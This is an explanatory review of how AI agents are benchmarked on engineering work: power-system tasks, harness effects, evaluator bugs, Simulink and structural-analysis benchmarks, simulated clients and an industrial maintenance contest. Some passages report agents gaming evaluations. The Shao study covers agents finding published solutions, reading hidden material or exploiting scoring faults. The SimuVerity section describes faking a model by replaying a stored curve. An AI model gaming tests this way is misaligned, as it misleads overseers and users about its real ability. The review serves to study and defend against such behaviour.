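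Each family has one public case and a generator that makes held-out cases by redrawing the public case's numbers from a private random seed. The generator keeps a new case only if a reference solver can solve it, the evaluator accepts the solution, and no small change to that solution scores higher. Anyone can read the generator's code, but developers can't see the cases in advance without the seed. In a trial, the generators produced 328 solvable cases, eight per family. Held-out cases protect against memorised answers, but they don't test how an agent would handle a kind of problem outside the 41 families.

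Trashchenkov ran three agents once on each public case and once on a new held-out case from each family.

| Agent and model | Feasible, public | Mean score, public | Feasible, held-out | Mean score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40/41 | 0.973 | 41/41 | 0.995 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 40/41 | 0.973 | 41/41 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash (free tier) | 39/41 | 0.951 | 40/41 | 0.973 |

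Each failed task lowers an agent's score by 0.024, and the three agents' scores on the public cases differ by less than that. Scores on the held-out cases are at least as high as on the public ones. Memorisation would have made them lower, though the held-out cases may have been slightly easier.

All three agents failed the same public task, scheduling electric cars that feed power back to the grid during an outage. Trashchenkov inspected the task, found no defect and concluded that the agents lacked the ability. That conclusion looks too strong, because Codex and Cursor both produced feasible answers to the held-out case from the same family. Something particular to the public case may have caused the failure, and a few more runs on new cases would probably show whether it did.

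### The same model in two harnesses

Each of these agents combines a model with a harness, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributes. Trashchenkov therefore ran four more models on the public cases in both OpenCode and Aider, a harness for editing code.

| Model | Mean score in OpenCode | Mean score in Aider | Difference, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 | about 3 |
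| GLM-4.6 | 0.78 | 0.44 | about 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 | about 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.66 | 0.53 | about 5 |

Every figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference could be chance. To measure the effect of chance on coding agents, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same model in the same harness. A rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of 45 hard tasks, and so did a change of harness. At that rate, about five of the 41 power-engineering tasks would change, usually with some going from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The gap for Kimi K2.5 could easily be chance, but the 14-task gap for GLM-4.6 almost certainly isn't.

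Harnesses mattered much less in most of the coding tests. Liu and Han found no harness that was consistently better across seven models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Those tests used coding harnesses for coding work, whereas Aider had to produce a calculated answer. How a harness is connected to the test can also make a large difference. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

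Time limits can also create a gap. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a longer time limit eliminated a 20-point difference between harnesses running GPT-5.4. Neither time nor formatting seems to explain the result for GLM-4.6, since Trashchenkov attributes the lower Aider scores overwhelmingly to wrong answers. Aider may have given the models less opportunity to run calculations and check them, but we can't determine this from the scores alone.

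Published scores are often labeled with only the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. A utility should therefore test an agent with the same model and harness it plans to use.

### Three agents disagree with the evaluator

In one family of tasks, the agent must find which section of a distribution line has a fault. Indicators along the line trip when they detect the surge of current that flows from the substation to the fault. Suppose the line runs from the substation through points A, B and C. If the indicators at A and B trip but the one at C doesn't, the surge passed B without reaching C, so the fault is between B and C.

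On one held-out case, all three agents named the same section, which fitted both the indicator readings and the pattern of customer complaints. The evaluator accepted only a different section, which contradicted the readings.

The evaluator set a boundary one position too far (an off-by-one error), counting the far end of the faulted section as part of the current's path. By this logic, a fault between B and C in the example above would trip the indicator at C too. When only A and B had tripped, the evaluator would therefore place the fault between A and B, where a repair crew would find the line intact.

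Trashchenkov guarded against such errors by requiring the evaluator to accept the reference solver's answer to every case. But the solver and the evaluator used the same function to predict the indicator readings, so both produced the same error and the public case passed. The published held-out scores presumably date from after the correction, because a correct agent would otherwise have failed that case and scored at most 0.976.

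A rough calculation shows how little evidence such agreement provides. Suppose one evaluator in 20 has an error in its physics, and an independently written solver agrees with a correct evaluator 95% of the time and makes the same mistake as a faulty one 5% of the time. If the two agree, the chance that the evaluator is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.3%. If the solver reuses the evaluator's code, they agree whether the code is right or wrong, so the chance stays at 5%. Trashchenkov has checked only three of the 41 evaluators against answers worked out by hand. Trashchenkov also compared every task with its cited source, but that review missed the indicator error.

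The indicator readings settled the question. Agreement among the three agents couldn't, because models trained on similar texts can share a misconception. Buchanan and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex look for defects in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. They agreed closely on what was wrong (Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.80). But the audit's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 35 tasks, of which only 20 were among the 28 that the maintainers eventually repaired.

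Trashchenkov recommends treating a unanimous failure as a probable defect until someone has inspected the task. This works only if agents rarely fail sound tasks. If each of three agents independently fails 5% of sound tasks, all three will fail about one sound task in 8,000, so a unanimous failure nearly always points to a defect. If each fails half of them, all three will fail one sound task in eight. In a set of 41 tasks, two of them defective, that would mean about five false alarms and two real ones. In practice, agents tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so false alarms become common at lower failure rates than this calculation suggests.

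The agents also have to be good enough to reach the defect. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes faults in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The faults appeared only once agents could finish the work and receive a wrong grade. Dan and colleagues found 54 suspect coding tasks by examining strong agents' failures, and an audit of the task files had missed 39 of them.

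### What a near-perfect score supports

An agent that gets all 41 tasks right has shown that it can apply many standard methods to small problems, with networks of only a few buses and short time series (a later section calculates how high a failure rate 41 successes still allow). The agent may write its own scratch code, but no task requires it to operate professional power-system software. Prototype agents can already operate such software. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) describes agents connected to Siemens' PSS/E, and Tsybina and colleagues describe one that runs studies in PowerFactory.

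Results from July 2026 show that an agent can fail when it has to work through other software on a larger grid. For *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, researchers built a typical grid-planning agent and tested it with prompts at six levels of difficulty, on grids of 100 to 100,000 buses. With GPT-5.4, the agent succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the two easiest levels on the 100-bus and 1,000-bus grids. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it succeeded in five of ten attempts at the easiest level. In the other five, it left out part of the load, noticed the mistake and tried again, but a faulty cache returned the old result.

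Neither model solved anything at the four harder levels. Asked to test single outages near a new load, GPT-5.4 spent 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) exploring the grid and never sent an outage to the solver. The failures on the two largest grids came from the surrounding code, which copied the whole network for every calculation and sent the model more data than it could take in. A later version works on a grid with 10,000 buses. None of these problems can show up in a benchmark whose data fit in one short file.

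*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that scores near the maximum may mean that agents have mastered a task or that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Both are probably true here, since the best agents seem able to apply these methods and 41 cases are too few to rank Codex against Cursor.

Trashchenkov accepts that the benchmark can't rank the best agents and defends it as a first filter for cheaper models. Utilities often have to use such models because of cost, confidentiality or the need to work offline. The cheaper models made serious mistakes, including a fault current a thousand times too small, schedules that violated a battery's charge limits, and the wrong answer on whether equipment would stay connected through a voltage dip.

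This is a good argument for using the benchmark to reject agents. An agent that gets a fault current wrong by a factor of a thousand isn't ready for an expensive trial on a full simulator. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, and it applies only to one combination of model and harness. GLM-4.6 might pass in OpenCode and fail in Aider. With one case per family, two models whose scores differ by a few tasks could swap ranks by chance, though the generator could easily supply more cases.

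Dan and colleagues defend their own nearly saturated coding test in similar terms. In October 2026 the best agent solved 99.4% of the test's tasks, while smaller, cheaper and open models solved between 87.2% and 97.5%. They add that such a test can catch faults in an agent product, because if an agent fails a task that every other recent system solves, the failure needs investigating.

### Faults in other benchmarks

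Other tests of AI agents have problems similar to the fault-location error. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, used a checklist to examine ten popular tests. A test has task validity if an agent can succeed only by having the ability being tested, and outcome validity if a pass means that the agent did the task. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

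The errors raised some scores and lowered others. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites lowered one agent's score on browser tasks by 28 points. An agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because the correct outcome in that 38% was to change nothing.

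The checklist recommends both using an automatic solver and inspecting surprising results. The power-engineering benchmark had a solver, but that solver contained the indicator error too, so only inspecting a surprising result revealed the error.

A more demanding check is to test the evaluator on answers already known to be right or wrong. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) require it to accept the reference solution and a harmless variation of it, and to reject an empty attempt and a slightly wrong answer. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the evaluator passed this check on 89 of 146 tasks. On another 33, it rejected only about half of the slightly wrong answers.

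Zhang, Bai and colleagues also audited the evaluators of 82 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. One language model looked for errors in the code, a second tried to refute its findings, and the researchers ran counterexamples where they could. At least 27 evaluators accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Of the 158 findings that survived the second model, 91 made an evaluator too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Unanimous failures can't expose a lenient evaluator, because the agents pass. (Some of the cloud-repair tests discussed later have this weakness, since a generic restart can pass them.)

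Known answers help to check an evaluator only if the reference solution is right. If a tester had derived them from the flawed fault-location solver, they would have labeled the true section a slightly wrong answer, and the evaluator would have passed the check by rejecting it.

Even a correct evaluator can give a misleading score if the agent reached the answer by a shortcut. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks for shortcuts such as finding a published solution, reading material that should have been hidden, or benefiting from a fault in the scoring. A language model reviewed the records, and a run counted only if its record showed that the credited result depended on the shortcut.

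The share of affected runs ranged from 0% to 67.0%. The Frontier Science benchmark accounted for 331 of the 431 affected runs, and 24 of AutoLab's 36 runs were affected. The researchers had selected five other groups of runs because they already looked suspicious, so the rates in those groups can't serve as estimates for their benchmarks. In the remaining groups combined, 21 of 1,377 runs (1.5%) were affected. Shortcuts therefore seem to be a severe problem in a few benchmarks and rare in many others. The method probably undercounts them, because it missed nine of 38 cases that people had identified in a sample from Frontier Science.

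In the five cases where Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. These cases don't show how large the distortion usually is. The power-engineering benchmark keeps its answers out of the agent's working folder, but Trashchenkov warns that this wouldn't stop an agent from searching the rest of the computer for them, and recommends isolated containers for competitive use.

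Repairing a benchmark can change scores a lot while leaving the ranking mostly intact. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on the original and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which people and language models had reviewed extensively before its release. Some agents gained more than ten points, but none moved more than three places, and the rank correlation was 0.958. Like the biased robot simulators described earlier, the faulty version was good enough for choosing between agents but not for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

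## Building simulation models and structural analyses

The power-engineering tasks in the previous section require the agent to submit a short file of numbers. Engineers also deliver working models that other people run, change and build on, and these models can be wrong in ways that no single number reveals. EngDesign (2025), an earlier test covering several engineering fields, scored language models' designs by simulating them. Two benchmarks from 2026 go further and require the agent to deliver the working model itself.

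### Simulink models that run but miss their requirements

Simulink is a program in which engineers draw a system as a block diagram. Each block stands for a calculation or a component, such as a motor, battery or controller, and the lines between blocks carry signals or power. Simulink then computes how the system behaves over time, so engineers can see, for example, whether a car brakes smoothly before anyone builds it.

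*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) contains 101 written specifications from ten fields, including robotics, batteries, aircraft and power electronics. The agent builds a model with MATLAB, the software Simulink is part of, and can simulate the model while working on it. The agent has no internet access and can't open MathWorks' example models.

One task asks for a model of a car's electric axle, with a battery, a motor, gears and a vehicle that recovers energy when it brakes. An agent could fake this by storing a plausible speed curve and playing it back. The file would load, compile and produce convincing graphs, but the graphs would be the same whatever the driver did. The specification forbids this, and the evaluator checks by running the model in five scenarios. In one, the driver asks for less acceleration, and the torque and speed must change in response. The benchmark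 has 595 such scenarios, about six per task, and the agents couldn't see them.

A model must first pass three gates. The agent has to deliver a file, the file has to run, and it has to qualify, which means that it contains the required parts, connects them and produces usable output. The evaluator then gives up to six scores from 0 to 100, for accuracy (A), output quality (Q), physical mechanism (M), control (C), robustness across operating conditions (R) and dynamic response (D). For the axle, the total is

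score = (A · M)^0.25 · C^0.20 · (Q · R · D)^0.10

Experts chose the weights separately for each task. Claude Opus 4.8 built an axle model for which four of its six scores were about 100. The other two were 78.25 for mechanism and 71.88 for control, where the axle model's response to the brake was weak. The total was 88.03, close to the 88.9 that an ordinary weighted average would have given. The formula penalizes a serious failure much more than the average does. If the control score had been zero, the total would have been zero, while the average would still have been about 75.

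| Agent | Delivered | Runs | Qualifies | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 94.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% | 42.86 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 98.7% | 94.7% | 75.6% | 41.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 97.0% | 88.1% | 61.4% | 28.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Code | 89.8% | 80.9% | 53.8% | 25.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code | 96.0% | 48.2% | 13.2% | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code | 30.4% | 13.5% | 6.3% | 1.60 |
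| Reference models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.01 |

Each agent tried every task three times. Opus had the best overall score, 42.86, but it was statistically tied with GPT-5.5, and both companies had released newer AI models by October. Opus lost 23 points on engineering models that never qualified and 34 on models that did. GPT-5.5 would have scored about 95% if the test had checked only whether its engineering models ran, but about one in five of those that ran failed to qualify.

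Scores also varied by field. Fewer than half of Opus's models qualified in power electronics and control, compared with 87% in battery systems, where the qualifying models averaged only 38 points. These figures are rough because each field had nine to eleven tasks, but a utility probably shouldn't assume that the overall score applies to its converters.

Agents depended heavily on being able to simulate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took ten tasks that Opus had done well on and disabled simulation, but left the tools for building and compiling. The share of qualifying models fell from 100% to 13%, and the average score from 78.46 to 7.88. Choosing tasks that Opus had done well on inflated the results with simulation, but not by nearly enough to explain the drop. An agent that builds a model of equipment it can't simulate will probably do much worse than its benchmark score suggests.

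### Correct models that are hard to read

Some older tests scored a Simulink model by how closely it resembled a reference. Experts compared 95 of Opus's models with the references and found that resemblance was a poor guide to quality. Of the 39 models that closely followed the reference, seven scored zero, including a robot arm with a recognisable chain of parts from base to gripper. Another 13 models differed substantially in structure, and those that qualified averaged 61.2, compared with 59.8 for the close followers.

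The evaluators used in place of resemblance could also contain errors, like the fault-location program in the previous section. To check for this, two engineers who had not helped design the evaluators rated 30 of the models without seeing the scores. The rank correlation between the scores and the engineers' average rating was 0.94, or 0.88 among the 18 models that scored above zero. This is good evidence that the scores rank models sensibly, but weaker evidence about any one of the 101 evaluators, since most of them had no model in the sample.

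The scores don't measure how readable a model's layout is. In one run, 31 of Opus's models scored at least 70, but experts judged eight of them severely disordered, with overlapping blocks and lines that were difficult to trace. By moving only blocks and lines, the experts removed every overlap and reduced the density of line crossings by 23% to 85%. The disorder doesn't change what a model computes, but it makes it harder for the next engineer to find the controller, see what feeds it and notice a mistake.

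### From a client's request to a structural report

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, July 2026) is both a workbench for structural-engineering agents and a benchmark of 150 scenarios. Suppose a client wants to know whether a steel beam spanning 6 metres, with a support at each end, is strong enough to carry 20 kN per metre.

The agent first records these requirements and asks for anything missing, such as the steel grade. It then builds a structural model, a file that lists the nodes (points in space), the members between them, their cross-sections, the supports and the loads. Validation software checks that the file is complete and consistent. Next, a solver such as OpenSees calculates displacements and forces. For this beam the largest bending moment is *wL*²/8, or 90 kN·m, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span. A code check compares this moment with the strength the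 design code allows, and the agent writes a report from the stored results.

If the agent had clamped both ends of the beam instead of resting them on supports, the largest moment would be *wL*²/12, or 60 kN·m. The solver would run normally, a beam with a third less strength than it needs could pass the code check, and the report would be consistent with both results.

Qin and colleagues therefore attach a list of checks, or assertions, to each scenario. As in Thinkingbox, an attempt succeeds only if it passes every one, so a good report can't make up for an incorrectly modeled support. In most scenarios, the agent's nodes, members and loads must match a reference model one to one, within 5 cm for positions and 5% for loads. The solver's results must then agree with stored results, normally within 1%.

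The stored results were better protected against shared errors than those in the power-engineering benchmark. The researchers repeated the calculations for the 53 two-dimensional reference models with a separately written program, checked simple beams against textbook formulas, and ran six three-dimensional frames in three solvers.

| Scenario type | Success per attempt | Succeeded in all three attempts | Best result per attempt |
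|---|---|---|---|
| Complete written request, specialised guidance | 82.9% | 67.3% | GLM-5.2, 97.3% |
| Complete written request, generic guidance | 22.0% | 14.0% | Claude Opus 4.8, 40.0% |
| Interactive | 82.6% | 72.4% | GLM-5.2, 90.0% |
| Image or CAD drawing | 53.2% | 32.7% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 76.7% |

The first three rows are averages over nine models, and the last row is an average over six. With images and drawings, agents recognised the type of structure 80% of the time but built a matching model only 54% of the time. Kimi-K2.6 ranked second in the interactive scenarios, at 88.7%, but last with drawings, at 13.3%.

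The difference between the first two rows comes from the harness. The models had the same solvers in both, but in the first they also had instructions for particular kinds of structure, such as steel frames. With these instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 4.0% to 88.7%. GLM-5.2 did about equally well in a different, general-purpose agent program with the same engineering instructions and tools, so the instructions and their accompanying validation rules probably matter more than the software that runs the agent.

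Part of that 61-point gain may be an artefact of the scoring. With generic guidance, 63% of attempts produced solver results but only 25% matched the reference model. An agent that divided the 6-metre beam into two members, with an extra node in the middle, would calculate the correct moment but still fail. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that valid models can differ in this way. Since the evaluator compares solver results only after the models match, the scores don't distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones. The specialised instructions may have taught agents the conventions of the reference models as well as better engineering. SimuVerity's finding that unusual structures can work just as well is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

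### Losing track during a conversation

In the interactive scenarios, a request is incomplete, contradictory, unrealistic or beyond what the software can do, or it develops over several turns. Some scenarios should end without an analysis, but the agent must still ask the right question or explain the problem. It can't pass by doing nothing, as it could in many of τ-bench's airline tasks.

Agents asked for missing information in 96% of the attempts that called for it and held back from an unsafe analysis in 98%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed all 303 checks of these two behaviours but still failed 15% of its interactive attempts, so those failures had other causes. An agent might, for instance, ask for a missing load, receive it, and then run the analysis without adding it to the model.

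Across the nine language models tested, 235 of 1,350 interactive attempts failed. In 96 of these, the first failed check concerned the meaning of the agent's reply; in 47, the structural model didn't match the reference; and in 45, the agent mishandled the exchange. Qin and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to keep the request, the structural model and the later steps consistent as a conversation develops. The 47 mismatched structural models support this directly. The 96 failures of meaning are less certain, because they were judged by a language model, GLM-5.2, whose verdicts nobody has compared with those of professional engineers. GLM-5.2 also had the highest interactive score, but favouritism is unlikely to fully explain this, because it also led on complete written requests with specialised guidance, where ordinary programs perform almost all the checks.

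### When a language model plays the client

A real client reads a draft, changes their mind and forgets to mention things. StructureClaw's fixed scenarios capture only some of this, and SimuVerity's specifications are complete from the start. Many interactive tests instead use a second language model to play the person who gives the requirements, as τ-bench does with its customers. Most of the evidence on how well these simulated users work comes from customer service.

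When an ordinary general-purpose model plays the customer, the simulation usually overestimates how often the agent succeeds. In the τ-bench study with 451 people described earlier, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Its success rate was higher with most of the 31 simulators than with real people. One retail task shows how simulated customers made the agent's work easier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't identify the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the participant needed eight.

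Simulators can also underestimate an agent's success rate. Four that were trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation all gave lower success rates than humans did. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, treats a similar result for one of them, UserLM, as a sign that realistic users expose weaknesses that cooperative ones hide. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instead think these small models fail to follow the task instructions, and they note that UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

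Results from October 2026 favour the second explanation. Kantharuban and Mueller, in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), compared simulators with 483 human conversations from the same study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The share of failures caused by the user differed by 54 percentage points between UserLM and real people. The paper reports the size of each simulator's error in the success rate but not its direction, which can be inferred only for the largest errors. A simulator called USP was off by 54 points. An overestimate that large would put the success rate above 100%, so the agent must have succeeded only about 7% of the time with USP.

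Making a simulator sound more human doesn't reliably make its results more accurate. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, a method called PPol scored best on one measure of natural behaviour, but its error in the success rate was 34 points, compared with 21 for the same model with no added personality. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method reduced the error to 12 points, but with Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than adding no personality. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found a similar problem when they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, hesitate and object to mistakes. It became less polite, as intended, but its outcomes moved further from the human ones.

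Measured success also depends on which model simulates the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only that model, success on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In tests with real people, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, a difference that a single simulated customer can't reproduce.

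Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with people, and found that the agent alone was to blame for 49% of the first group and 24% of the second. Most failures with people began with the customer, who misunderstood something or carried out only part of the task. A developer who worked from the failures with simulated customers would concentrate on the agent's execution and might never work on helping a confused customer.

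*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports more reassuring figures. Its researchers judged only four of 312 replies from a simulated user to be wrong, and changing the model behind the user barely affected the agent's score. But they compared the replies with what they thought a person would say, and no real users took part, so the simulated user could still be easier to work with than a real one even if each reply is plausible.

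### Clients who approve broken work

The evidence closest to engineering comes from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026). It uses 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on web applications, games, design files and automated workflows. The researchers replayed such sessions with simulated users and deliberately introduced ten kinds of flaws into some of the simulators, for example by telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent. They then tested whether existing methods for judging simulators could detect these flaws.

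None of the four existing methods caught more than six of the ten faults, and none caught the favouritism. One of them, VISTA, almost always scored a group of simulated users told to approve broken work higher than the ordinary group. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a new method that catches all ten faults, but the result is less impressive because they also chose the faults. When only half the users in a group approved broken work, the new method's measures of group behaviour couldn't reliably identify that group.

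Real people also accept faulty work. Participants in the τ-bench study said that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the scoring program marked as failures. The program may have been too strict in some of these cases, but customers can't see the database, just as a building's owner can't see that a beam has the wrong supports. A test of engineering agents should therefore score the delivered file with a separate evaluator, as both SimuVerity and StructureClaw do, and use the simulated client only to supply requirements and reactions. Even then, an undemanding client can end the session before the agent has to make a difficult correction.

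No study reviewed here compares simulated and real clients on structural or control engineering, so the customer-service errors can't be used to correct engineering scores. If engineering clients leave out as much information as retail customers do, scores from a cooperative simulator will be too high. Testers could check this by running a small sample of the tasks with real clients, using the same agent and evaluator.

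### After the agent delivers the file

Neither benchmark tests whether the description given to the agent matches the real world. StructureClaw's files can record a site category and a seismic intensity, but no scenario requires an inspection for soft ground under one column or corrosion in an existing beam. An agent can match the reference model exactly and still analyse a building that differs from the real one. SimuVerity likewise tests an axle against its specification, not against measurements from a real axle.

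Even StructureClaw does little to test the code check and the report. Its main scoring rules don't cover whether a structure meets the design code, and only four scenarios require a report. Qin and colleagues state that success doesn't establish suitability for construction, full code compliance or equivalence to professional review. A licensed engineer who signs a design has to ask whether the assumptions are reasonable and who is responsible if they aren't. The two experts who rated SimuVerity's models did so to check the evaluator, and didn't have to decide whether to sign a design.

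Neither benchmark tests how easily a colleague can later change a file, for example to lengthen a span or replace a motor. Software teams have a similar problem with code that passes its tests but that reviewers won't accept. Testers could start with the eight disordered Simulink models, giving engineers either the original or the tidied version, asking for the same change, and comparing how long they take and how many errors they introduce.

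## An industrial maintenance contest: public scores and hidden scores

A buyer who picks the best agent on one set of tasks assumes that it will also do well on the next set. In autumn 2025, a contest in industrial maintenance tested this assumption by scoring the same agents on two sets of questions. It used *AssetOpsBench*, the IBM benchmark discussed earlier, which requires agents to succeed consistently.

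### Questions about chillers

AssetOpsBench has 141 scenarios, most of them about cooling equipment in data centres. The main data come from four chillers (which produce cold water) and two air-handling units. An agent can consult 2.3 million sensor readings, 4,200 work orders (records of maintenance jobs) covering 11 years, and 53 entries on how components fail.

A coordinating agent divides each request among four specialist agents. One fetches sensor data, another matches possible failures to the sensors that could detect them, a third runs forecasts and looks for anomalies, and the last handles work orders.

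In one scenario, a user asks how much energy Chiller 9 will consume in the week of 27 April 2020. The power sensor read zero for most of the previous week because the chiller wasn't running. The agent should notice this and reply that it can't make a forecast, rather than feed the zeros to the forecasting model and report the result.

A language model judges each run against an expert's description of a good response. The developers compared candidate judges with four experts on 40 tasks. They chose Llama 4 Maverick because it agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4.1, which reached only 69% accuracy. As an agent, GPT-4.1 had the best result in the benchmark's original tests, completing 65% of tasks when it chose each step as it went. When it had to plan every step in advance, it completed 38%.

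### How the contest worked

In the contest's planning track, teams could change only the prompt that breaks a request into steps, and in the execution track, only the code that carries out those steps. Every team had to use Llama-3-70B, already an old model by then, so the contest compared the prompts and code used with the model and can't show how newer models would rank.

In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report that 149 teams registered but only 11 earned a final ranking in both tracks. Teams could submit up to 50 times and saw their scores on 11 "public" scenarios, but never saw the questions. The organizers then ran each team's best public submission in each track on 11 hidden scenarios.

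According to the paper's overview, the hidden scenarios come from unseen classes of equipment, but the paper's list of questions contradicts this. One public question asks for all events on a particular chiller in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart asks for the events in the first week of that month. Other hidden questions name a different sensor, chiller or forecasting model. The contest therefore tested whether agents could handle a modest change in the request, not whether skill with chillers carries over to pumps or turbines.

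### The average held and the order changed

The intervals in this table come from a follow-up paper, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
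| 95% interval for the correlation | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

With 11 scenarios, each is worth 100/11, or 9.09 points. In execution, the public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45 because it solved eight public scenarios but only five hidden ones. Two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64, or from five scenarios to seven. Such gains and losses almost cancelled out. Together, the 13 teams solved two fewer hidden scenarios than public ones, so the mean fell by only 1.4 points.

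In the execution track, the public scores were a reliable guide to how well the agents did on average in the hidden scenarios, but a plant manager who used them to choose an agent would have picked one that did worse than average there. In the planning track, the mean fell 11.3 points from the public scores to the hidden ones, while the agents' ranking stayed roughly the same.

### How much of the reshuffle was chance?

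The execution result, a correlation of −0.13, is weak evidence. With only 13 teams, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 in size to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The interval includes both strongly negative correlations and one of 0.45, which would make the public ranking somewhat useful. The teams also shared only five public scores, so many were tied. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public standing doesn't predict hidden performance, but the follow-up paper, which has the same first author, more cautiously calls the execution result "suggestive only".

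The scenarios made it hard to tell agents apart. Three of the 11 public scenarios, all about work orders, went unsolved in almost every run, so the practical maximum was eight out of 11, or 72.73. Four planning teams tied at that score. One had made only cosmetic changes to the organizers' starter prompt, while another had written a prompt about 12 times as long.

Every run failed the same four hidden scenarios, so the most a run could solve was seven, for a score of 63.64. The execution leader solved three fewer hidden scenarios than public ones, and because of this limit it would have dropped at least one however good it was.

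Three of these four hidden scenarios again concerned work orders. The fourth asked what types of time-series analysis the system supports. All 35 runs of it scored zero on every criterion, including clarity, but none made anything up. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues think the agents declined to act. A fault in the scoring or logging seems at least as likely, since agents usually answered a similar public question correctly. Someone should inspect a question that every agent fails, according to the rule from the power-engineering benchmark.

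Choosing each team's best public submission also inflated the public scores. Suppose an agent solves each of the eight solvable public scenarios 70% of the time. It will solve 5.6 on average, for a score of about 51. If the team submits it ten times unchanged, its best score will be at least 63.64 about 95% of the time. Its hidden score comes from a single attempt and will usually be lower. This probably explains part of the fall in planning scores, since teams submitted more often there, and the extra unsolved scenario may explain some of the rest.

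Chance also affects the hidden scores. On the seven hidden scenarios that anyone solved, about 74% of runs succeeded. If an agent had that success rate on each of them, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The hidden execution scores listed for individual teams range from 45.45 to 63.64, so repeated runs of one agent could produce a similar spread.

This makes it hard to say which designs hold up best. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues suggest that one of the teams that rose from five scenarios to seven did so because it had a fallback agent to take over when the first one failed. The design is sensible, but a gain of two scenarios on a single run could easily be luck.

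The official ranking was also sensitive to how the scores were combined. The formula gave public scores twice the weight of hidden ones, so the leader, which solved eight public scenarios and five hidden ones, received almost exactly the same execution score as a team that solved seven of each. A third component, meant to count for 10%, had almost no effect because the organizers left it on a scale of 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

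### A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

In June 2026, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues proposed that leaderboards stop ranking agents by their average score alone and take predictive validity into account. They measure it as the correlation between agents' ranks on the original tasks and on new ones. They describe three tests, each with a larger change than the one before:

- **Held-out scenarios.** Testers split a benchmark at random, rank the agents on one part and check the ranking on the other. Passing means little because the two parts are so similar, but failing is a serious warning.
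- **New equipment.** Testers rank the agents on five of six groups of tasks, such as chillers, compressors and hydraulic pumps, and check the ranking on the sixth. They repeat this until each group has been left out once.
- **Altered requests.** Testers reword a request, rename the equipment, express the dates differently or add irrelevant details. An agent that really solved the original task should solve these versions too.

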